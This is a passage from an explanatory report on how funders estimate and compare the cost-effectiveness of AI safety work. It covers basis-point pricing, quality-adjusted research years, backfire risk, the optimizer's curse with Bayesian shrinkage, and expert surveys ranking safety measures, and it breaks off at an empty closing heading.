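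The low threshold comes from dividing $3–15 billion of available funding by a total existential risk of 7–30 percent. It rises with available funding, so more recent budgets would put it higher. For the high threshold, Sempere imagined 10 to 100 million people working for 5 to 50 years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 100 percent to zero. A project that costs more than that per unit of risk reduction is probably grossly inefficient. The high threshold is more than 500 times the low one, so together they identify only very good and very bad projects.

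### Counting research instead of risk

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, commissioned models that avoid basis points altogether. They measure programmes that bring people into AI safety research in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). According to *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, the number per participant is:

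scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI) dt

The integral runs over 60 years. Scientist-equivalence is 1 for a research scientist, 10 for a professor, and 0.1 for an engineer or a doctoral student. A programme's benefit is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

In a simple example, $200,000 supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2 percent chance of becoming a research scientist. They graduate in two years and then work for 58 years, with no discounting. If the programme moves them to adversarial robustness from a topic with no relevance to safety, each student contributes an expected 0.02 × 58, or 1.16, QARYs. The ten produce 11.6 QARYs, or 58 QARYs per million dollars. The full models also estimate all the other terms.

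| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (ten days for high school students) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course in machine learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Funding a talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
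| Funding a talented doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

Stipends did twice as well as paying a scientist directly, and the student group did nearly as well as the scientist. The Atlas Fellowship's high cost per participant lowered its result. The summer course, which the Center itself had run, did badly because it changed participants' later research topics only slightly.

These results depend heavily on a time discount that makes research 20 percent less valuable for each year of delay, on the argument that early researchers can shape a young field. Research done ten years from now is therefore worth about a tenth as much as research done today. The student group ranks first among the four student programmes at very high discount rates, because some of its members are already doctoral students, but ties for last at very low rates. Most of the inputs were second-hand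 guesses made after "a short moment of thought", and the modellers had not discussed the Atlas figures with that programme's key organisers.

QARYs measure only technical research, so a lobbyist who wins a good law or a diplomat who negotiates a treaty produces none. They also don't measure how much a year of research reduces the risk. The stipends cost about $2.9 million per basis point if one QARY removes a thousandth of a basis point, but about $294 million if it removes a hundred-thousandth. The models can help a funder choose between two training schemes, but not between a training scheme and a liability law.

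### The value of one more researcher

Dividing the community's total cost by its total effect gives an average, but a new donor or researcher needs the marginal value. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, an estimate from 2022, originally credited a newcomer with an average share of the community's impact. After a reader noticed this, the author added a correction that depends on how much the community would achieve at half its size. If half the researchers would achieve 80 percent as much, and each additional researcher adds less than the one before by a constant proportion, the next researcher adds only about 18 percent of the average. The same correction would raise Sempere's median price from $26.7 million to about $144 million per basis point. However, Sempere thinks MATS probably does at least as well as the average because it selects unusually talented people.

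Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, concluded that an early-career AI safety researcher does as much good as someone who gives about $5 million a year to GiveWell's recommended charities. The calculation multiplies five quantities: the probability of an AI catastrophe, the share of that risk the research removes (5 percent for each doubling of all research done so far), one graduate's share of the field's work, a 30 percent chance that nobody equally good would have taken the job, and about 90 billion present and future people.

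Hazem reported that Samotsvety, a forecasting group, put the probability of catastrophe at 0.75 percent, but its actual estimate was 25 percent. A member of the group pointed this out about six weeks later. Using the correct figure and changing nothing else would multiply the value of the career by 33. Hazem left the article as it was, with a warning that other numbers might be wrong, and now endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Even without the error, the choice of forecaster could matter more than everything else in the calculation. The expert forecasters in one tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, about 1/66 of Samotsvety's figure.

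### Interventions that may backfire

Michael Dickens, a researcher who commented on Hazem's estimate, thought its biggest omission was the chance that safety research does harm. He believes much past safety research sped up AI development by making AI easier to commercialize. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for decades, argued in the same discussion that even useless work does harm, because it takes attention from better work and can give a false impression of progress.

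Sempere worries that safety advocates, by drawing attention to how powerful AI could be, may have encouraged less scrupulous people to build it. Sempere notes that the rationality community, a movement closely tied to AI safety, was involved in the creation of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose successes attracted imitators. Yet Sempere counts only the benefits when pricing safety research, on the grounds that technical work is relatively harmless.

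Including the harm a programme might do can change the price of risk reduction a lot. For example, a $100 million programme might have a 70 percent chance of lowering the risk by ten basis points and a 30 percent chance of backfiring.

| Increase in risk if it backfires | Expected reduction | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 basis points | $14.3 million |
| 3 basis points | 6.1 basis points | $16.4 million |
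| 10 basis points | 4 basis points | $25 million |
| 20 basis points | 1 basis point | $100 million |
| 30 basis points | −2 basis points | not worth funding even if free |

The same 30 percent chance of harm can therefore raise the price slightly if the harm would be small, or make the programme worse than nothing if the harm would exceed about 23 basis points. Many failures would plausibly do less harm than that, such as a research project that only wastes people's time. But a programme that starts a race between companies could easily do more harm than its success would have done good.

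The 2023 model by Rethink Priorities, which covers global health, animal welfare and existential risk, allows for this possibility by randomly determining in each simulation whether a project helps, does nothing or backfires. According to a commenter on Hazem's post, the default for a small AI project is a 96.4 percent chance of no effect. If there is an effect, it is good 70 percent of the time, and a harmful effect is 30 percent as large as a good one, as in the second row of the table.

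When the model includes the distant future, 150,000 simulations are too few to tell whether the average effect is good or bad. The estimate switches between positive and negative from one run to the next and settles only after billions of simulations. Nearly all the value, positive or negative, comes from rare cases in which humanity spreads through space for a very long time. Rethink Priorities also warns that if projects backfired more often in the futures where humanity expands fastest, their expected value could be massively negative.

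Sempere suggests three responses. Funders can limit themselves to work with little potential for harm, such as interpretability (research on how AI systems work internally), although safety work can still draw attention to AI's power. They can accept some chance of harm. Or they can argue that AI already gets so much attention that a little more will make no difference. This argument has become stronger as the industry has grown, but it does not address Dickens's worry about research that helps companies build better products.

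In May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a fund that uses a newer model to divide donations among AI safety, biosecurity, nuclear policy, global health and animal welfare funds. The model allocates money in steps of $2 million and lowers a fund's score as it receives more. Some of the ethical views it combines give extra weight to avoiding harm, and a strongly risk-averse donor who cares about the distant future may avoid a fund with a high enough chance of raising existential risk. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, the model does not yet distinguish between projects that become less likely to succeed as they grow and projects that become more likely to backfire. Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund* reports that the fund's first round allocated more than $700,000. Rethink Priorities has less confidence in the split among the catastrophic-risk funds than in its other splits, because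 that split depends on how much of the risk comes from AI.

### Are explicit estimates worth making?

Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked for public estimates of how much a donation to particular organisations would reduce AI risk. Funders and researchers explained why hardly any existed. Dickens said such estimates would require inventing highly uncertain inputs, that readers would disagree about them, and that changing them would radically change the results. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had earlier worked at GiveWell, added that estimates go out of date quickly. For example, an election can sharply reduce the value of an organisation that works with one political party. GiveWell, by contrast, can draw on slow, careful studies. Zabel mentioned one that took about eight years, which is longer than most of the AI safety field has existed.

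Other explanations were more about incentives. A member of Manifund's staff pointed out that people who criticize colleagues in a tight-knit field have to be able to tolerate a bad reaction, and that large funders risk their reputations by publishing analyses when they don't have to. Manifund has since released an analysis of YouTube channels about AI safety. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors who give more than $100,000 a year to the field, does use cost-effectiveness estimates.

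Dickens still thinks people should make more cost-effectiveness estimates. One reason, given in Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*, is that people who call a project "unlikely" to succeed may mean a 1 percent chance or a 0.001 percent chance, and this thousandfold difference isn't visible until they choose a number. Sceptics reply that modellers can adjust the inputs until they get the answer they want. Rethink Priorities counters that informal reasoning makes this easier, because nobody can see the adjustments.

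Explicit numbers make some mistakes easier to find. A reader can find Sempere's conversion error with one division, and an outsider found Hazem's wrong probability because it was written down. The same web page from Rethink Priorities contains another error. Rethink Priorities argues there that a 0.001 percent improvement in how a funder allocates hundreds of millions of dollars could justify spending a million on modelling. But 0.001 percent of $500 million is $5,000. The improvement would have to be 0.2 percent, which is still modest if projects differ in value by orders of magnitude. The share of risk that safety research has removed is a guess that can't be checked this way, and a median of $26.7 million looks more precise than that guess allows.

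Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, proposed in the same discussion that estimates should be conditional, stating what an extra million dollars would do if a given set of assumptions were true. Sempere's model can already be read this way. It gives a price of $4 million per basis point if the community has removed 200 basis points of risk, and $813 million if it has removed one. Two funders who hold these views would disagree about whether to pay for safety research at all. They could still agree on which of two similar training schemes to fund, because the disputed number changes both prices by the same factor. But it would affect a comparison between training researchers and changing a law.

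## What happens when the best of hundreds of rough estimates is picked?

Anyone who ranks interventions by estimated value and funds the top one should expect it to do less good than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this effect the optimizer's curse. It occurs even when every estimate is right on average, because the funder picks the highest. Ranking hundreds of rough estimates therefore tends to bring mistakes like the deworming error to the top.

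### Why unbiased estimates disappoint

An estimate is the true value plus an error. Smith and Winkler use "true value" to mean what an analyst would find with unlimited time and money. An option can rank first because it is good or because its error is large and positive, and usually both contribute.

In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and the estimation errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so someone who always picks the highest will be disappointed by that much on average. The average disappointment rises to 1.54 with ten options, about 2 with 30, as Luke Muehlhauser notes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011), and about 2.75 with 200. It also grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the errors.

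*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that also covers options of different value. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the best option. The best option's estimate is right on average, so the highest estimate is on average at least the best option's true value. But the option chosen cannot be worth more than the best one and will sometimes be worth less, so on average its estimate is higher than its true value.

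The curse is weaker when the options' true values are far apart. Suppose there are three options, with equal gaps between their true values. If each gap is one standard deviation of the estimation errors, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73 percent of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations. If the gaps are three times as large, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 98 percent of the time, and the average disappointment falls to 0.07. These numbers come from a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007). Their original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in a simulation.

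The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is about overestimating the result, not making bad decisions. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet. But picking the highest estimate can be a bad choice when some estimates are much noisier than others.

### An example with 200 interventions

Suppose a funder has estimates for 200 AI risk interventions. The interventions' true values vary around the median with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so about two thirds are within a factor of three of the median. The estimates' errors have a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude, so about two thirds of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. That much error is realistic, since Sempere's range for the price of a basis point, $1.8 million to $1.25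 billion, implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 orders of magnitude if it is a 90 percent range.

The variances of independent quantities add, so the estimates have a variance of 0.5² + 1² = 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.12. The highest of 200 draws from a bell curve lies about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean.

| | Orders of magnitude above the median | Multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|
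| Highest estimate | 2.75 × 1.12 = 3.07 | about 1,200 |
| Likely true value of that intervention | 3.07 × 0.2 = 0.61 | about 4 |
| True value of the best intervention | 2.75 × 0.5 = 1.37 | about 24 |

The factor of 0.2 in the second row comes from Bayesian shrinkage, the remedy that Smith and Winkler recommend. The funder starts with a prior, a probability distribution for what interventions are worth before seeing any estimates. Each estimate then moves the funder away from the middle of the prior, but only part of the way:

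share of the distance = variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)

Here that is 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or a fifth. An intervention that seems to be worth 1,200 times the median is therefore probably worth about four times the median. Choosing it is still much better than choosing at random, but the top intervention in a perfect ranking would be worth six times as much as this one.

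When all the errors are the same size, shrinkage pulls every estimate toward the median by the same proportion, so the order stays the same. When the errors differ, the order can change. Suppose a funder has a rough guess that a treaty is worth 1,000 times the median, with an error of 1.5 orders of magnitude, and a careful study that puts a training scheme at ten times the median, with an error of 0.3. Shrinkage keeps 0.25 ÷ 2.5, or 0.1, of the treaty's three orders of magnitude above the median. That leaves 0.3, or about twice the median. The training scheme keeps 0.25 ÷ 0.34, or 0.74, of its one order of magnitude, which is about five times the median. The training scheme is now the better choice, although its original estimate was a hundred times lower.

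Errors that all the estimates share, such as a wrong figure for the total risk from AI, matter less because they don't change the ranking. If 0.64 of the error variance of 1 in the main example is shared and 0.36 is specific to each intervention, the top choice is typically worth about eight times the median instead of four times.

### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, made the best-known argument for adjusting such figures in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He objected to donors who multiply several guesses together and give wherever the product is highest. Some of them argued that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best, because so much is at stake that any imaginable chance of success would be enough.

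Karnofsky compares this to choosing a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars over one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, avoids this mistake by effectively giving every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score, which was 3.66. Under that rule, three 5-star reviews produce a score of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 produce 4.70.

Karnofsky applied the shrinkage formula to charities, with mathematics by Dario Amodei. Suppose the prior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that an action is worth X, with an error that is also X. The adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1). A claim of 2 is then worth 0.4, and a claim of 10 only about 0.1. The larger claim counts for less because its error is larger too. On this model, donors who multiply an enormous figure by a 0.01 percent chance of being right have adjusted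 far too little, though they may think they are being cautious.

Karnofsky did not want donors to apply the formula mechanically. A prior requires a reference class, and it isn't clear whether a deworming charity belongs with other deworming charities, all health charities or all charities. He preferred to state an intuition openly and let others challenge it, and to give more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support.

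### Where does the prior come from?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Giving What We Can, a group that encourages effective donations, agreed that donors should adjust their estimates. But he argued that the fault lay in unadjusted inputs, and that maximizing expected value is still right when donors calculate it correctly. Amodei objected that expected value may be the right goal, but in practice explicit calculations are often too hard to do well, and experience and rough rules can serve the goal better. Another commenter, Jonah S., answered that charities may differ by many orders of magnitude, and that intuition is often insensitive to differences that large.

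The adjustment also depends heavily on how much the true values of the 200 interventions vary, which nobody has measured. If they varied by 1 order of magnitude instead of 0.5, an estimate of 1,200 times the median would shrink to 35 times the median instead of four. BeerAdvocate had no formal justification for choosing ten extra reviews either, and Karnofsky recalls that its rankings changed dramatically when the site chose a smaller number.

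Companies with enough past results can estimate the prior from data. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* for Meta, which runs randomized tests of changes to its products and launches the changes that look best. Their method also adjusts the shrinkage to each experiment, and it reduced bias more than existing methods did. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the right correction also depends on the aim, such as stating the chosen option's value accurately or losing as little as possible by choosing wrongly.

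AI risk funders have no comparable record of outcomes, so they can see how much their estimates vary but not how much of that variation is error. In the example, the estimates have a variance of 1.25. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude, the true values must have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.9, the figure for the true values rises to 0.66, and if the errors have a standard deviation of 1.1, it falls to 0.2. A 10 percent mistake about the size of the errors can therefore more than halve the apparent differences between interventions.

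Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former GiveWell analyst, argues that the Bayesian remedy is unworkable in most such cases because it requires data that nobody has. Treating every possibility as equally likely doesn't solve this, since ignorance "is not a probability distribution". The analyst thinks Karnofsky's intuitions are sensible but shouldn't be called a prior, which is partly a dispute over a word. A donor who ignores the prior and takes every estimate literally in effect assumes that true values vary without limit, which is a much stranger guess than 0.5 orders of magnitude.

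### Priors that bury the best options

The shape of the prior matters as well as its width. Bell curves have thin tails, so extreme values are almost impossible. In the example, an intervention 100 times as good as the median lies four standard deviations out, which happens about once in 32,000 draws. One 1,000 times as good lies six standard deviations out, which happens about once in a billion draws. A funder who holds this prior can hardly ever recognize an exceptional intervention.

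Suppose a careful evaluation, with an error of 0.5 orders of magnitude, puts an intervention's value at 1,000 times the median. The thin-tailed prior shrinks this estimate to 32 times the median. But if one intervention in 20 belongs to an unusual class whose values vary by 2 orders of magnitude, the same evaluation implies a 98 percent chance that this intervention belongs to that class. If it does, it is probably worth about 670 times the median. A rough estimate of 1,000 times the median, with an error of 1 order of magnitude, would still imply a 28 percent chance that the intervention belongs to the class.

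Health data suggest that extreme values do occur. Cost-effectiveness in the WHO-CHOICE package for Southeast Asia varied by a factor of about 100,000, although some of that spread is surely error. Ord argued that even on a logarithmic scale, a bell curve fits health interventions only approximately, because some do harm and others save as much money as they cost, which makes their cost-effectiveness unlimited. Karnofsky replied that most of the argument did not depend on the distribution's exact shape. Any sensible prior would discount a wild guess, but the shape largely determines how much evidence a funder should require before believing that an intervention is exceptional, and some proposals to prevent an AI catastrophe may well be exceptional.

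### Adjusting inputs instead of results

GiveWell tries to correct for the curse without a formal prior. GiveWell researcher Adam Salisbury explains that staff adjust the inputs of their models rather than the final result. For example, one study found that treating children for worms raised their adult incomes. Nobody had replicated the result, and it looked implausibly large, so GiveWell multiplies it by 0.13. Staff find it easier to judge whether an effect on income is plausible than whether a cost-effectiveness figure is. Similarly, a funder of AI policy could ask how much any auditing law is likely to lower the risk before trusting a figure of 20 basis points.

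Noah Haber, a critic who won a prize in a GiveWell contest, proposed ranking programmes by a pessimistic figure, such as the 20th percentile of the range of possible results. Salisbury objects that this would penalize programmes twice, because GiveWell has already adjusted the inputs. Without such adjustments, the rule can be too lenient. Applied to the two raw estimates above, it scores the treaty at about 55 times the median and the training scheme at about six times, so the treaty still ranks higher. GiveWell also cannot tell whether its corrections are the right size, since it rarely observes the true values.

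### Tiers in place of ranks

Rough estimates are too imprecise to rank interventions in an exact order. In the 200-intervention example, an intervention whose estimate is ten times another's is truly better only about 62 percent of the time. Even when the estimate is a thousand times higher, the ranking is right only about 83 percent of the time. If the errors were 0.3 orders of magnitude instead of 1, a ranking based on a tenfold gap would be right about 98 percent of the time.

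Sorting interventions into broad tiers works much better, because a tier can be right even when the order within it is wrong. A funder's chance of keeping the truly best of the 200 interventions rises quickly as the funder keeps more of them.

| Interventions kept, by estimate | Chance that the best one is included |
|---|---|
| Top 1 | 7% |
| Top 20 | 48% |
| Top 50 | 73% |
| Top 100 | 91% |
| All but the bottom 50 | 98% |

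A funder can therefore drop the weakest quarter with little risk of losing the best intervention, but keeping only the top estimate would almost certainly lose it. The top quarter is typically worth almost four times as much as the bottom quarter, so even a random choice from the top quarter is a real improvement on a random choice from the whole list. If the estimates differ in quality, the funder should shrink them before sorting them into tiers, or the least reliable estimates will dominate the top tier.

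More evidence can make the tiers narrower. Karnofsky and Coverage Critic, who disagree about priors, both recommend looking for interventions that do well under several different kinds of analysis. If each intervention has four independent estimates, each with an error of 1, their average has an error of 0.5, and the top choice among the 200 is typically worth about nine times the median instead of four times. Averaging would help much less if all four estimates relied on the same mistaken assumption.

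## What do expert panels rank highest, and how firm are their rankings?

Since 2023, several research teams have asked panels of experts which AI safety measures they favour. Funders can use such estimates when they have no data on outcomes. The panels mostly favour evaluations, audits and monitoring, but the order of their favourites is much less certain because it often depends on a few answers and on how the organisers framed the question.

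### Practices for AI companies

The forerunner was *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), by Schuett and colleagues. They invited 92 experts from AI companies, academia and civil society, and 51 replied. Respondents rated how far they agreed with 50 practices for companies trying to build AI as capable as humans. On average, 85 percent agreed with a practice, and 4.5 percent of all ratings expressed disagreement. Seven practices tied at 98 percent agreement, including pre-release risk assessments, tests for dangerous capabilities and third-party audits.

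The survey was meant to inform the drafting of an industry standard. Near-unanimous approval helps with that, and Schuett and colleagues call it "a feature, not a bug", but it doesn't help a company choose among the 50 practices if it can adopt only five. They also suspect that agreement was higher because the statements did not specify exactly how a company should carry out each practice.

In Uuk and colleagues' *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, 76 of 303 invited experts rated 27 measures against four kinds of harm named in the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, bias and discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) harm. Each expert also picked the ten measures they thought would work best in combination.

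Three measures had the highest agreement for all four harms. Depending on the harm, agreement was 70 to 91 percent for reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, 70 to 86 percent for risk assessments before release, and 62 to 87 percent for third-party audits before release. Almost two thirds of the experts included audits in their ten measures. A ban on high-stakes uses did better in the combinations than when experts rated it alone, and access for outside researchers did worse, but the team warns that inconsistent answers could explain such shifts.

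These percentages show how many experts think a measure would work, not how much harm it would prevent. Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to assume that each measure was required by law, carried out well by companies and supervised by a competent regulator, and they left out costs. These assumptions make measures that are hard to enforce look more effective. A funder considering a campaign for an auditing law would also need to estimate how likely a competent regulator is. The team acknowledges that the survey may overstate the measures' practical effect, and that respondents who agreed a measure would work did not necessarily endorse it. People from industry, who may know most about putting such measures into practice, made up 17.2 percent of those invited but only 7.9 percent of respondents.

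### Technical research areas

The survey that comes closest to a full ranking is by O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers, of whom 53 answered between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise, then rated the areas in those categories from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on two statements:

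- *Importance:* solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- *Tractability:* an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

The researchers multiplied the two averages to get a score for "promise", with a maximum of 25.

| Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise | Promise with four average ratings added |
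|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 | 16.8 |
| CBRN evaluations | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 | 16.2 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 | 16.7 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 | 17.7 |
| Evaluating cyberattack skills | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 | 16.2 |
| Detecting hidden abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 | 17.5 |

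Six of the top ten areas involve better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Theoretical work on why deep learning succeeds ranked near the bottom, and the lowest score was 4.67.

The ranking covers only 76 areas, because O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 that had received two or fewer ratings on either question. The dropped areas include every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, as well as research on keeping AI from concentrating power and tests of whether AI can automate AI research. Their absence from the ranking does not mean that experts thought little of them.

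### How few answers decide the order

The survey collected 546 assessments, or about five per area. The top-ranked area received three importance ratings, all of them 5. If one rater had answered 3 instead, the average would have been 4.33 and the score about 18.4 (4.33 × 4.25), which would have put the area sixth. An answer of 4 would have put it third.

The order is uncertain even where more people gave ratings. Sixteen people rated the detection of hidden abilities, more than rated any other area, and they agreed closely, with variances of 0.38 for importance and 0.20 for tractability. If the two averages are treated as independent, the 95 percent margin on the area's score is still about 1.6 points either way. The resulting range, roughly 17.0 to 20.2, includes every score from third place to sixteenth.

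Areas with few raters are also more likely to end up at the top or bottom by luck, which is the optimizer's curse again. BeerAdvocate's remedy of adding imaginary ratings at the average works here too. Across the 76 areas, importance averages about 3.8 and tractability about 3.5. The last column of the table shows the ranking after adding four ratings at those averages to every area. Monitoring AI agents comes first and detecting hidden abilities second. Four is arbitrary, but adding even two ratings puts monitoring first.

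An average rating can also hide disagreement. Research on AI architectures whose safety can be formally verified ranked 45th, based on ratings from twelve specialists. Their ratings had standard deviations of about 1.6 for importance and 1.7 for tractability, where the maximum possible for twelve answers on a five-point scale is about 2.1. Some of these specialists would fund the area early and others hardly at all, so almost none of them hold the moderate view that its middling rank suggests.

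O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional, and as one piece of evidence among many. They suggest paying participants in a future round to get more responses. They also point out that the field moves quickly. By the time they published in May 2025, reasoning models had already raised problems the survey did not cover.

### What the promise score measures

Multiplying importance by tractability makes sense when both are quantities. If solving a problem would remove 100 basis points of risk, and $10 million would solve 2 percent of it, that money would remove 2 basis points. But agreement ratings only have an order, so the step from "neutral" to "agree" may not equal the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". Numbering the answers from 0 to 4 would be equally valid. In this survey, doing so leaves the top ten in the same order, so the choice of numbering matters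 less than the shortage of raters.

A more serious problem is that the scale squeezes large differences into a small range. The highest promise score is only about four and a half times the lowest, while the cost-effectiveness of health interventions can differ by a factor of thousands. An area that would halve the risk and one that would lower it by a tenth could both get a 5 for importance, since both reductions are significant. The scale also has no score for research that would make things worse. One respondent worried that the top-ranked area, forecasting new abilities, might also help advance dangerous ones, but even someone who was sure it would do harm could score it no lower than 1, the same as useless work.

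The fixed budget of $10 million over two years favours quick, cheap projects. Access control and interface hardening, which limits who and what can reach a model's parameters, got 4.75 for importance, the joint third-highest rating in the survey. Its tractability was only 2.75, so it ranked 44th. A government with $500 million to spend might reasonably put it near the top. O'Brien and colleagues say they wanted to advise funders on near-term grants, not on "grand-challenge" bets. They list the important but difficult areas separately, most of them in security, and recommend larger programmes of two to five years for them. The Peregrine interviews, by contrast, assumed unlimited money.

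The newer *AI Security Priorities* (2026) asked more than 20 experts to each name the ten most important and the ten most cost-effective priorities in AI security. It measured cost-effectiveness differently, by weighing an area's importance against the effort it requires and how much others are already doing about it. This brings the score closer to marginal value.

Specialists may also overrate their own fields. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written the papers chosen as examples of each area, and people rarely spend years on a subject they think unimportant. Different groups also rated different areas, so one generous group could raise the scores of its whole field. The CHNRI method for health research reduces this second problem by having the experts score every idea. O'Brien and colleagues argue that having everyone rate their own field should spread the bias more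 evenly. They cannot check this because the survey was anonymous, and they suggest recording respondents' fields next time.

The survey offers a little evidence that specialists do not always promote their own subject. Respondents who had picked deep learning theory as an area of expertise rated most of it low in importance, with averages between 2 and 2.67. But if some groups favor their own field and others don't, the bias does not cancel out, and the ranking may partly reflect which fields have more enthusiastic members.

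### Large risks and good interventions

The MIT Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, had a much larger panel, with 272 experts. Between September and November 2025, 34 to 163 of them rated each of the 24 risks. They estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, meaning more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to things like democracy. They made separate estimates for a scenario where governments and organisations carry on as they are and one where they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

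On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if nothing changes. The table shows four of the five risks they rated most severe.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Share removed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 45% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 45% |
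| Centralization of power | 18.0% | 11% | 40% |
| Competitive dynamics (races between developers or states) | 16.6% | 7% | 60% |

Competitive dynamics is the least likely of the four to cause a catastrophe if nothing changes, but the experts expected mitigations to remove the largest share of its risk. Environmental harm was not among the five most severe risks, but even with mitigations its chance of causing a catastrophe is 12 percent, the same as for dangerous capabilities. A funder who started with the largest risk would miss these differences.

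The reductions do not rank interventions either. The researchers did not define the mitigations, so one expert may have imagined a treaty and another a few industry standards. The researchers also did not ask about costs, so the figures cannot show which reduction would cost the least per basis point.

The Delphi researchers give three possible reasons why the chance of catastrophe fell most for the larger risks: those risks may be easier to reduce, mitigations may already be under way, or the chance may have had more room to fall. The study cannot show which of these reasons apply. The researchers say that they ranked perceived danger, not the value of addressing it, and they propose a separate Delphi study of how effective and tractable the mitigations are.

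Even the order of the risks is uncertain. The five rated most severe averaged between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale. The 95 percent range for the chance of catastrophe runs from 16.9 to 26.4 percent for dangerous capabilities and from 12.1 to 24.8 percent for centralization of power, so the two ranges overlap heavily. When the experts named the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics and false information dropped out of the top five, and overreliance on AI rose from 20th to eighth. One reason may be that only people with relevant expertise rated a risk's severity, while everyone could name any risk as a concern.

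### Leaders at a summit and a single reviewer

In two other exercises, participants said more directly where extra effort should go. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in the field of existential risk rated whether various problems should get more or fewer resources, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Work to prevent people from using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state, had the highest average, at +0.78. Work against takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, averaged −0.14.

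The same people could choose up to three of 14 fields that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15 percent chose technical safety research, which came tenth. The question was about additional resources, and technical work already has many, so the low ranking does not mean that the leaders think technical research unimportant.

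One critic objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views, and that widely read memos at the summit had promoted the threat of human takeover. The critic guessed that attendees represented about 30 percent of thinking on AI safety. An organiser replied that attendees themselves had upvoted many of those memos, and that many attendees had probably answered before reading them. The critic also thought the question was ambiguous, because respondents could assume either a fixed budget, where more for one problem meant less for another, or a growing budget, where every problem could get more.

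Dickens carried out the other exercise alone, spending three months on a review of 34 areas and 77 organisations for Rethink Priorities. The review names four top projects, in no particular order: talking to policymakers about extinction risk, drafting legislation, persuading AI companies to train models to consider animals, and finding ways to make advanced AI go well for animals.

The main argument for the two policy projects is that advocacy is neglected. Dickens cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that AI governance has three times as many researchers as advocates. Research is also slow to have an effect, and there may be little time. But advocacy can backfire, and Dickens believes some already has, by convincing people that AI was important enough to build. The proposed remedy is to stress AI's danger rather than its power.

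Dickens decided early to look only at advocacy and animal welfare, and doubts that searching alignment research would have led to any recommendations there. The review therefore makes a case for advocacy but does not compare it with technical projects. Dickens acknowledges this limit, and also acknowledges spending only an hour on some topics that could have filled a doctoral dissertation.

### Where the panels agree and conflict

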